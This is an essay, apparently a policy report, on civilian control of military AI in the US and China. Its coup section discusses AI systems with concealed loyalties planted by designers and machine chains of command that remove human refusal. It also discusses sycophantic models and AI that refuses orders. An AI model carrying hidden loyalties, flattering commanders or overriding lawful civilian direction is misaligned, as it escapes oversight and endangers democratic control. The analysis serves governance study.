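Lindsay joked that war at machine speed is always ten years away. The joke is somewhat less apt now that AI has been used to rank targets in Iran, although people still approved the strikes. The rest of his argument is more convincing when the enemy adapts. However, it shows only that people will remain necessary, and those people may not be officers, just as Parnas's programmers were not necessarily officers. A force could depend heavily on human judgement but get much of it from a supplier's staff.

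Lindsay's reasoning is also less reassuring about the use of force at home. By his account, AI should work best in orderly, well-documented settings, and a government's own capital is one of them. Machines that perform poorly against a foreign army might still be good enough to guard ministries or watch officials.

### Why a coup needs cooperation

Objective control relies on officers who decline to seize power and refuse plainly unlawful orders. It also relies on the fact that a coup needs many people to help or at least stand aside. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey them. Many conscripts heard it on transistor radios and refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days.

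*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove a check on coups. Anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a plotter needs fewer of these people. The plotter may be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company.

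The report describes three ways it could arise. Leaders might openly make the systems loyal to them personally instead of to their office or the law. Someone might build in a secret loyalty that later users can't easily detect. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a government's diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce as a safeguard against tyranny.

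The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and report it. If a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If machines reduce the number of people to ten, that chance rises to about 60 per cent. Real officers watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. Adding machines wouldn't restore the check, since a thousand copies of one model would probably respond to the same order in much the same way.

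#### How much would a plotter have to automate?

Machines would not need to replace the whole army to make a coup possible, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene. *Law-Following AI* describes a fictional case set in 2032 in which human officers still serve throughout the chain of command. A president bypasses them by having an AI adviser pass a team of AI agents her order to kill her election opponent.

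The story suggests that the thing to measure is whether an unbroken line of machines runs from the person giving an order to the force that carries it out, not the share of military jobs done by machines. Hegseth's plan to give three million staff access to commercial AI models creates no such line, because the staff remain in their posts and can refuse orders. A unit of autonomous weapons that took its orders directly from a headquarters might create one. Putting an officer who can refuse orders at one point in that line would be an easy precaution.

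#### Who would maintain the systems?

Military machines need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and the people who provide them could refuse to help. Refusal is a stronger check on years of rule by machine than on a coup, which may be over before anything breaks. After a coup, the new rulers can also threaten or pay the technicians. If AI learns to do the repairs, the check becomes weaker still, although someone must still handle the hardware.

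Parnas's argument about missile defence also applies to plotters. Their systems would have to work the first time, in a political crisis that nobody could rehearse realistically. The machines would also have to obey them, and *Law-Following AI* reports that current training methods often fail to make AI systems behave reliably as their makers intend. Plotters therefore could not be certain that their machines would be loyal, just as governments cannot be certain that theirs will follow the law.

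#### Would rival forces remain?

A single automated unit would still face the rest of the army, the police and, in the United States, the state militias that the founders wanted as a counterweight. Those forces might defeat it, or their existence might deter the attempt. This protection would be weaker if all of them relied on the same supplier's model, because one hidden loyalty or fault could then affect forces that are formally independent. It would also be weaker if the automated force became so much stronger than the others that they saw no point in resisting.

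The argument therefore seems right about the direction of the risk, but it is much less certain when the risk would become serious. The argument also doesn't depend on human officers being reliable. Brazil's officers seized power in 1964, but a check that sometimes fails is still worth keeping, particularly if the alternative is a force in which nobody can refuse orders.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

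O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors propose building AI that refuses illegal orders. Their law-following AI would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. It would also not use illegal means to carry out a legal order. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might harm the boss.

Human officials have personal reasons not to break the law, such as fear of prison, but an AI system has none unless its designers build in a substitute. Suing the government afterwards is a weak remedy because legal immunity often protects the state and its officials. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them state power.

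*Law-Following AI* suggests several ways to enforce this. Officials could test each system before use and reject those that fail. Congress could declare official acts by an untested AI agent void. It could also require the government to run AI agents only on chips that refuse to support uncertified ones, which would make compute part of the enforcement. The paper also gives two reasons to be sceptical of simply banning AI agents from government. The public would lose useful services, and foreign rivals might use the agents anyway.

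AI systems are getting better at legal reasoning. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal tests. But a system that understands the law will not necessarily follow it under pressure, and a test can miss a loyalty that the system's designer deliberately concealed.

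A machine that refuses its commanders is open to the same objection from civilian control as a disobedient soldier, which is that nobody elected it. If an AI system blocks a foolish but lawful order, it takes away what Feaver defends as civilians' right to be wrong, and it may do so across an entire force at once. An officer who refuses can explain himself to a court-martial, and a minister can replace him the same day. Replacing a model throughout a fleet could take much longer, and might be impossible during an attack.

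O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors acknowledge that someone must decide what the law means. A machine that relied on its own reading might reach a conclusion that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many disputes over legal limits on the executive, often including those over a president's power to use force, are unlikely ever to reach a court. In the United States the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the machines follow these interpretations, a president planning something illegal could first declare it legal, but if they don't, whoever trained the machines has overruled an elected official on a point of law.

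Power might also pass to judges. If a single district judge could change the interpretation used by every government AI system, one mistaken ruling would have enormous effects, so one proposal is to use panels of randomly chosen judges. In a dictatorship, an AI system that rigorously followed the law would help enforce repressive laws.

A narrow duty to refuse answers part of the objection. American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, but they need not disobey every order whose legality is debatable. A military AI system could likewise refuse only plainly criminal orders, such as an order to arrest the legislature, and pass doubtful cases to a human lawyer. It should also take no action beyond refusing, since a machine that acted against its commanders to protect the constitution would itself be using force without civilian authority. Civilians would then keep their right to be wrong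 about almost everything the armed forces do.

The narrow rule, under which a machine looks only for plain illegality, would miss some coups because plotters often give their actions a legal form. In 1964 the head of Brazil's Senate declared the presidency vacant while President Goulart was still in the country. A machine following the rule might have accepted the declaration, as many people did.

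Someone must also be able to correct a refusal rule that turns out to be wrong. A rule that a commander can switch off alone offers no protection against that commander, but if only the supplier can change it, a private company gains a veto over the armed forces. Requiring both the executive and the legislature to approve changes would be slower, but it would prevent a president or a general from removing the rule alone.

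## How do ruling parties and presidents control military AI through loyalty?

China has the largest armed forces now under subjective control. Its National Defence Law places the People's Liberation Army (PLA) under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, and the party condemns the idea that the army should serve the state instead. Officers therefore answer to one civilian group, which has no lawful rivals.

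### How the party commands the army

The Central Military Commission commands the PLA. The party and the state each have a commission of that name, but both have the same members, so the party makes the decisions. The commission has had seven seats since 2017. Xi Jinping, who leads the party and is China's president, chairs it and is its only civilian. A rule called the Chairman Responsibility System channels operational authority through Xi and his personal staff, as the political scientist Lim (2026) explains in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

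Lower down, the party pairs commanders with political officers, called commissars in larger units. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, describes the political officer as a co-leader of the unit who influences operations and personnel. He teaches party doctrine and checks that soldiers follow it. He is also a soldier, so the party is using some officers to watch others. Commanders and political officers settle important matters together, through party committees in larger units and party branches in companies.

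The party also has to check the loyalty of the officers who enforce it. Miao Hua ran the commission's Political Work Department, which oversees the political officers, until his suspension in November 2024. The party formally removed him in October 2025 and has not named a successor. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. That left only one of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022, Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

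The party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu in September. The state news agency Xinhua said their cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money" (CNA, *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party*, 2026). In late October a meeting of the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior figures, both civilians and soldiers (Business Today, *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials as Xi Jinping tightens grip*). It left five of the commission's seven seats empty (Mann, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, 2026).

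Lim had pointed out in August that one such meeting could refill the commission, and inferred that Xi could tolerate the vacancies. The October meeting supports that inference, though Xi may have found nobody he trusts. Personal ties did not protect Xi's own people. HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, a republished Japanese analysis, reports that the 33 included an aide who had served Xi since his years as a provincial party secretary. Corruption may explain many of these cases, and outsiders can't tell which. Either way, even a leader who picks his own officers has difficulty verifying their loyalty.

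### Who buys the army's AI, and from whom

Xi has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", the party's word for building AI into the armed forces. Little is public about how the commission turns this into particular programmes, but procurement notices show who wins the contracts. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned firms and research institutions with defence ties. But of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies reporting no state ownership.

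Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. These figures leave out secret contracts, and some of the apparently private firms probably have undisclosed state ties. Even so, the party is buying some of its military AI from companies outside the old defence industry. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* adds that the PLA is adopting commercially available Chinese language models. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the security firm Recorded Future, judges it very likely that the PLA and its suppliers have adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work.

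Party discipline reaches suppliers to some extent. Investigations have extended to the big defence firms and the scientists who design weapons, and at least nine members of China's scientific academies have lost their titles in recent years, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026). Investigators can find a bribe in a contract without understanding the software.

### Using AI to watch officers

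*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests made to suppliers in the same two years. One was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. Another was for software that could search payment records for gambling and recover information from deleted apps. A third was for a tool to score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had registered on. It is often unclear from the requests whether the targets are soldiers or civilians, and a request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working system.

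Such tools would give the party information that doesn't depend on a political officer's willingness to report his colleague. They would be better at finding officers who are vulnerable to bribery or blackmail than officers who privately doubt Xi, because a careful plotter may have no habit, such as online gambling, for the tools to detect.

They would also produce many false alarms. The PLA has about two million people on active duty. Suppose that 1,000 of them were disloyal, and that a system caught 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag nearly 21,000 people, of whom only 900 were disloyal. Investigators would have to clear about 22 loyal people for every disloyal one they found, and officials in a frightened army would be afraid of clearing someone who turned out to be disloyal.

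AI might also let leaders depend less on officers. Probasco and her co-authors think the PLA may want decision aids partly because it lacks trust in its officers' decision-making skills. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that leaders troubled by corruption in the high command could also turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. Advice can help an incompetent officer, but leaders would have to supervise or replace a disloyal one, and replacing him with a machine would be a much larger step than giving him a decision aid.

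### What Chinese military writers say

In public, the PLA rejects that step. Lim searched articles published in the *PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper, between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave the human commander the final decision over AI, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share giving this assurance grew from 4.7% to 6.1%. One article, published on New Year's Eve 2024, said AI must remain a "tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

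Lim found that the writers mostly defend the commander on operational grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war. These arguments outnumbered appeals to party control by well over 20 to one. This looks like Huntington's professional officer defending his sphere, but nothing appears in the newspaper without permission, and Lim's method counts phrases, which doesn't show what officers believe. Officers may also find it safer to defend their jobs against software than against the party.

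In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that PLA scientists had given an AI commander supreme command in computer war games, but had confined it to the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, the principle that "the Party commands the gun" reserves supreme command for the Central Military Commission.

The *PLA Daily* has also warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to tell users what they want to hear. Its article, which the South China Morning Post described in June 2026, said a flattering system could confirm a decision the commander had already made and ignore the alternatives. Purges encourage the same behaviour in staff officers. In late 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". If units still inflate their reports, an AI system that relies on them will learn the inflated figures.

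Lim found no article that connected fear of the purges with bad data for military AI, though he concedes that writers may have noticed the connection and been unable to say so. The problem affects systems that assess whether the army is ready for war more than software that finds ships in satellite images, because readiness assessments depend more on what officers report about their own units. Those assessments are also the advice Xi would most need if he distrusted his generals.

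### What a commissar can't see

A political officer can judge a commander by reading his file, sitting in on his meetings and noticing whom he trusts, but these methods don't work on a model. Even if a model answers his questions about party doctrine perfectly, the answers don't show him how it ranks targets or whether its supplier hid a loyalty in it. Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* describes guidance that treats the ability to reach ordinary soldiers and deal with their concerns as a basic test of a political officer's competence. That test is sensible for someone who manages soldiers, but it doesn't measure whether he can read an engineer's report.

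Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on China's military quoted in The Washington Times (2025), thinks that giving political commissars equal authority with commanders may hinder rapid decisions with AI. If the party wants the full speed it acquired an AI system for, it has to let the system act without the commissar's consent, which removes a check on the commander.

The party could train technical commissars or send its own engineers to test the models. It would then depend on those engineers much as it now depends on political officers, and it would have to watch them too. For now, AI is probably more useful to the party for watching individual officers than for controlling operations. Monitoring phones is an established technique, but nobody yet has a reliable way to find a loyalty that a skilled designer has hidden in a model.

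### The American dispute

American officers swear loyalty to the Constitution, and their chain of command includes no political party. Americans disagree over whether dismissals since 2025 are replacing that loyalty with loyalty to President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Early in 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who would obstruct the president's orders. In April 2026 he ousted the Army's highest-ranking officer (ABC News, *Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George*, 2026). The Army's civilian head, Dan Driscoll, resigned at the end of August, according to *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026).

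In late October Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's chief planner. Sylvia's predecessor had lost the same job a year earlier after reported clashes with Hegseth (Cook, 2026, *Hegseth fires top military planner*). By then at least 26 generals and admirals had left under Hegseth, according to The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Goons Scramble to Trash Fired Top General*.

The administration can make a strong case from the principle of civilian control itself, because voters elected the president and not the generals. If he could dismiss only officers who had broken a rule, those who disliked his policies could carry them out slowly and keep their posts, leaving him little real authority as commander-in-chief. Truman dismissed MacArthur without waiting for him to commit a crime, and the war leaders Cohen admired replaced commanders who failed to satisfy them. A president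 may also want legal advisers who share his reading of the law, as long as courts can still overrule him.

Hegseth describes the changes as accountability, and has ordered the armed forces to cut a fifth of their roughly 800 posts for generals and admirals by January 2027. Hot Air's *Hegseth Fires a Three-Star for Leaking to the Press* (2026), a commentary supporting him, puts the removals so far at around 25, which would be about 3 per cent of the total. That is too few to call a wholesale purge, but those removed include the head of the Army and two successive chief planners, who had more influence than their number suggests.

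Critics start from the reasons for the dismissals. El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained* lists four that officials or reporters have given: leaks, disagreements with Hegseth, past work on diversity programmes, and closeness to General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs whom Trump often attacks. The Pentagon has confirmed only leaks as a reason, and only for Sylvia.

If the reports are right, the diversity cases are the critics' best evidence, because the officers who ran those programmes were carrying out the lawful policy of earlier civilian leaders. An officer who sees a colleague dismissed for obeying the last president may consider the next election before obeying the present one. Such dismissals would tie officers to one civilian group against its rivals, as Huntington's definition of subjective control requires, and so would dismissing a general for his friends.

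Some of the critics are Republicans. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the planned cuts seemed "targeted on ideology", and Senator Joni Ernst complained that Hegseth had not explained them to senators before acting, The Daily Beast reports in *Republican Senators Rip Hegseth Over Shock Purge*. The Pentagon denies that Hegseth bases promotion decisions on race or sex.

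### Telling lawful direction from personal loyalty

A president can lawfully dismiss people to enforce discipline or to secure loyalty, so the power to dismiss doesn't show which purpose a dismissal served. Sylvia's case may provide some evidence. The Pentagon says he leaked classified information and that it has referred the matter to the Justice Department. It has published no proof, and the Joint Staff withdrew a statement praising his 32 years of service. A conviction would make his dismissal look like ordinary discipline. Suspicion that it was about loyalty will grow if prosecutors quietly drop the case, although they drop weak cases for many reasons.

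Comparing cases would give better evidence. It would support the administration's case if Hegseth also punished officers whose leaks had helped him, or if generals who argued against a policy in private but carried it out kept their jobs. It would count against him if officers with similar records were treated differently depending on their friends or their service under earlier presidents. Successors chosen for competence should also be acceptable to the other party, and the Senate could judge whether they were if it received written reasons for each removal.

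Little of this evidence is public. The reported motives come largely from unnamed officials, and the administration has not explained most of the removals. If some officers were dismissed over their links to Milley or to diversity programmes, as reported, those dismissals were subjective control. The removals are still far smaller in scale than those in China, where the ruling party chooses the successors with no independent legislature to check its choices.

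### Machines that obey whoever commands them

An officer loyal to the presidency and an officer loyal to one president will usually behave alike. They differ when the president loses an election and won't leave office, or gives a plainly criminal order. An AI system that carries out commands from anyone with its passwords has neither kind of loyalty, so it will carry out commands from a defeated president's staff if they still have the passwords.

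A perfectly obedient AI system would also be a problem for China's rulers, because it would not be loyal to the party. A general who captured the system's headquarters could use it against the Central Military Commission, and there would be no political officer beside it to object.

With such machines, a president could also keep control through fewer loyal appointees, because only the few posts that manage access and approve software changes would need dependable people. The dismissal of military lawyers also matters because, under the "any lawful use" contracts that Hegseth ordered, the lawyers who advise commanders on what is lawful help decide what the systems may do.

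Civilians can partly test in advance whether a military AI system obeys an office or the particular people who hold it. In a rehearsal of a change of government, technicians could cancel the outgoing officials' access and then have those officials send the system an order. If the system carries out the order, it obeys those people rather than their office.

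## How well can elected officials see into American military AI programmes?

Monitoring is whatever civilians do to learn whether the armed forces are acting as instructed. Rehearsing a change of government to find out whom a system obeys is one example. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver built a theory of civilian control around monitoring. He borrowed agency theory from economics, which describes a principal who gives a job to an agent and can't watch all of the work. Civilian leaders have this problem with the armed forces, as a homeowner does with a builder.

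In Feaver's sense, an officer shirks when he doesn't do what civilians want, however hard he works. If a minister cancels a weapon and a colonel spends his evenings keeping the project alive under another name, the colonel is shirking. Feaver argued that officers don't obey automatically, because they consider whether civilians will catch and punish them.

In simplified form, an officer complies when p × c is greater than s, where p is the chance that civilians both detect and punish his shirking, c is how much the punishment would hurt him, and s is what he gains by shirking.

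Suppose the government orders a general to stop using a targeting model. Keeping the model is worth 4 units to him and losing his career would be a loss of 10, so he complies only if p, the chance that he is caught and punished, is above 0.4. Ten auditors watch programmes like his and would discover a breach two times in three. Ministers punish three-quarters of the breaches they hear about. p is therefore 0.5 and his expected loss from keeping the model is 5, so he gives it up.

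The government then cuts the auditors to three, and the chance of discovery falls in proportion, to one in five. This lowers p to 0.15 and the expected penalty to 1.5, so the general keeps the model, although the order and the penalty for disobeying it have not changed. To make him obey without rehiring anyone, ministers would need a penalty of about 27, which they may not have if dismissal is the harshest one available. They could also reduce what he gains by disobeying by offering him an approved model that is almost as good.

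Auditors can't solve the problem alone. If ministers punished only a third of the breaches they heard about, p could never rise above 0.33, and the general would keep his model even if the auditors saw everything. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines two American cases in which there was little doubt about the insubordination: MacArthur's in Korea, and that of General Colin Powell, who scuttled President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Clinton left Powell in his post.

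Officers also obey for reasons other than fear of being caught. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to Feaver's theory, and Feaver now gives more weight to norms. The formula can allow for this, since an officer who thinks disobedience is wrong gains less from it.

Feaver's principal is the civilian executive, which poses a harder problem for the United States because Congress must also oversee the Pentagon, and a civilian runs it. If the defence secretary dismisses auditors, he may still learn what he wants to know from his own staff, while Congress learns less. Most of the evidence on American military AI concerns what Congress can see.

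### How AI changes the cost of monitoring

The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises Feaver as arguing that civilians are likely to watch the military less closely when monitoring is harder. AI can make monitoring easier because software can record its own use. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon teams that write software with AI have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use. Any AI service they use for proprietary software must also let designated authorities audit it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An inspector could use these records to quickly find every program that a faulty model had helped to write. Such records would be more valuable for targeting systems, but the rules cover only how teams develop software.

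AI also helps to write the reports that Congress demands. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's AI office, said AI can draft a yearly report in five hours instead of 200 (Fortune, 2026). The law required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each took 200 hours, writing them all would occupy about 140 people full-time, so AI could save much of that work.

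Congress may learn less from reports drafted by an AI model, though. Staff who spend 200 hours on a report have to question colleagues and chase missing figures. A model has only the folder of papers it is given, and readers in Congress can't tell from fluent prose which figures nobody checked.

Opaque models and secrecy make monitoring harder. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, in a government survey, the Air Force complained of a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. The Marine Corps said that tools for checking AI were not available on its classified systems. Outsiders can see least of what happens on those systems, so checks by users matter more there.

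The slow pace of audits is also a problem. The survey was part of an audit that began in September 2024 and took 25 months. If a supplier released a new model every three months, and the Pentagon put each one into service within the 30 days Hegseth wants, eight new versions would have entered service before the auditors published.

### The president's memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that what they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". (Other clauses restrict what suppliers may do to a system after selling it.)

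The memorandum, at least in its wording, upholds the chain of command. It traces accountability from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission, and defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Taken literally, this definition excludes machines. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for civil liberties "at every level of command".

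The definition of control is weaker, because it requires only that somebody can monitor a system's operation and results and correct the system when needed. A colonel who could monitor the system and shut it off would meet that definition, regardless of what his civilian superiors knew.

The memorandum also requires a good deal of reporting within the executive branch. Agencies that keep a contractor despite repeated breaches of the policy must tell two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods for testing AI. None of the reports goes to Congress, and the memorandum orders a classified annex without providing for Congress to see it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)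 that the document pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The reporting rules support a narrower complaint, that the memorandum provides for the president, but not Congress, to be informed about military AI.

### The secretary, the AI office and the services

Hegseth shifted the president's policy towards speed before the president had put that policy in writing. In his January strategy, he set new timelines and told the department to measure what new AI adds to its missions. The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name since 2021 for its work on making AI safe and trustworthy. It "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress.

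The change matters for monitoring because auditors compare what an office does with what it promised to do. A programme that bought an unrestricted model and tested it badly could now claim to meet part of the standard. The older ethical principles remain, but offices have to weigh them against a newer instruction from a more powerful official.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, or CDAO, is supposed to oversee these programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* recounts that the 2021 memorandum that created the office was meant to produce an "empowered" official. The office reported to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it down a level to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

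Some analysts warned that the move could bury the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it lets the office "move much more quickly". Both may be right, because an office can deliver its own software faster but have less power to stop anyone else's. The office's new chief also runs the Pentagon's drive for innovation, so a safety objection now has to get past him before it reaches the deputy secretary.

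The armed services and defence agencies run the projects under guidance from the AI office, and each service decides how to carry out that guidance and with which staff. GAO found that the office knew of 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. Officials thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Other federal agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in an earlier review of generative AI. Congress therefore has no complete list of uses from which to choose what to inspect.

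### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 gives civilians inside the Pentagon their clearest say over a military AI system. The January 2023 version requires approval for many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Two civilian under secretaries and a military officer, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must agree each time. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

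Much therefore depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that nobody can agree on the term, and recommends updating the directive's definitions instead of starting again. The directive clearly covers a drone that picks its own target, but it generally doesn't cover software that ranks buildings for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves nearly everything it proposes. The tools that ranked targets in Iran could thus influence thousands of strikes without review by the under secretaries.

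NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The Pentagon did not appear to have published an update by early December, and it is unclear whether it has issued one internally. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

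Congress has since also required regular reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons, in the 2025 act, and notice of waivers, in the 2026 act. Congress can learn from these when officials have used the directive's procedures, but it would not learn about a system that officials had decided was outside the directive's scope.

### What the auditors found

A Senate committee asked GAO, in a committee report, to examine how the Pentagon was applying its Responsible AI guidance. GAO reviewed documents, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself.

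The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so it can't show what Hegseth's January strategy has changed. It covered ten projects, under 3 per cent of the 378 that the AI office knew about, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The survey is better read as ten interviews about how oversight works in practice.

According to EconoTimes, seven of the ten respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's output once it was in use, and the other three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not, though an office may report no risks either because its system is safe or because nobody has looked carefully. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, six priorities that the deputy secretary set out in 2021. Nine of the ten components had at least begun to set up an oversight body in their guidance.

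Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not a "department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ignoring a tenet is therefore not exactly disobedience. In Feaver's terms, an office that does so risks very little, because civilians have not clearly ordered it to do anything. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when a missing requirement may be easy to add.

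The Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was reorganising. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

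The division also runs a working council where the services compare problems. It did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, a gap that covered most of GAO's survey period. Officials blamed other work, such as guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four components had difficulties that they thought the others could have helped with. The council meets again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

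The division's three filled posts happen to match the number of auditors in the invented example, but its staff mostly write guidance and tools, and GAO did not report finding anyone defying an order. Still, with so few staff in the division, the services are less likely to notice their own mistakes, and Congress is less likely to hear about them.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. The Pentagon has been slow to act on earlier advice. In August 2024 it promised to identify its AI workforce by September 2026, but a year later it had given no update on its progress, according to GAO. GAO can publish its findings but can't punish anyone for ignoring them, so it has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the older recommendations, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible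 AI Council, Staffing* reports.

### Fewer people to test weapons

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office more closely matches the example of the shrinking audit staff. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether military systems work under realistic conditions, and reports to both the secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractors' support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later recovered in part. The changes affected the oversight of 173 weapon programmes, according to Legis1's report on another GAO study.

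Hegseth's memo said the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the forces more lethal and efficient. Independent testing takes time, and a drone that enters service after the enemy has learned to jam it is of little use. But it also gives Congress evidence that comes from neither the supplier nor the service that wants the weapon. With fewer testers, members have to rely more on people who have a stake in the programme.

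Hegseth, a civilian, gave a lawful order to his own department, so no officer shirked. The order made the department harder for Congress to monitor, and Hegseth may have lost little information that he wanted himself.

### What Congress has asked for

The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must propose how the Pentagon should evaluate and govern AI more advanced than any now in use, and how to limit its risks. This includes artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people across most intellectual tasks. The committee's report to the defence committees in Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

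The deputy secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, and the other members are also senior Pentagon officials. They have access to secret programmes and can act on their conclusions. But Congress has in effect asked the Pentagon to describe its own future conduct. The committee's report will be more useful if it commits the Pentagon to things Congress can check, such as which official may approve a system's use or what test result would stop it. Little is public about the committee's work so far.

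Congress has not finished the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version on 4 June after debates about the Iran war and the Pentagon's purchasing. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected in mid-November that Congress would settle the act and the defence spending bill together, which leaves the rules for AI held up by a dispute over the size of the budget.

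### The money for autonomous warfare

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a Pentagon organisation that works on drones and other autonomous systems. The administration asked Congress to raise its budget from $225 million in 2026 to nearly $55 billion in 2027, more than 200 times as much.

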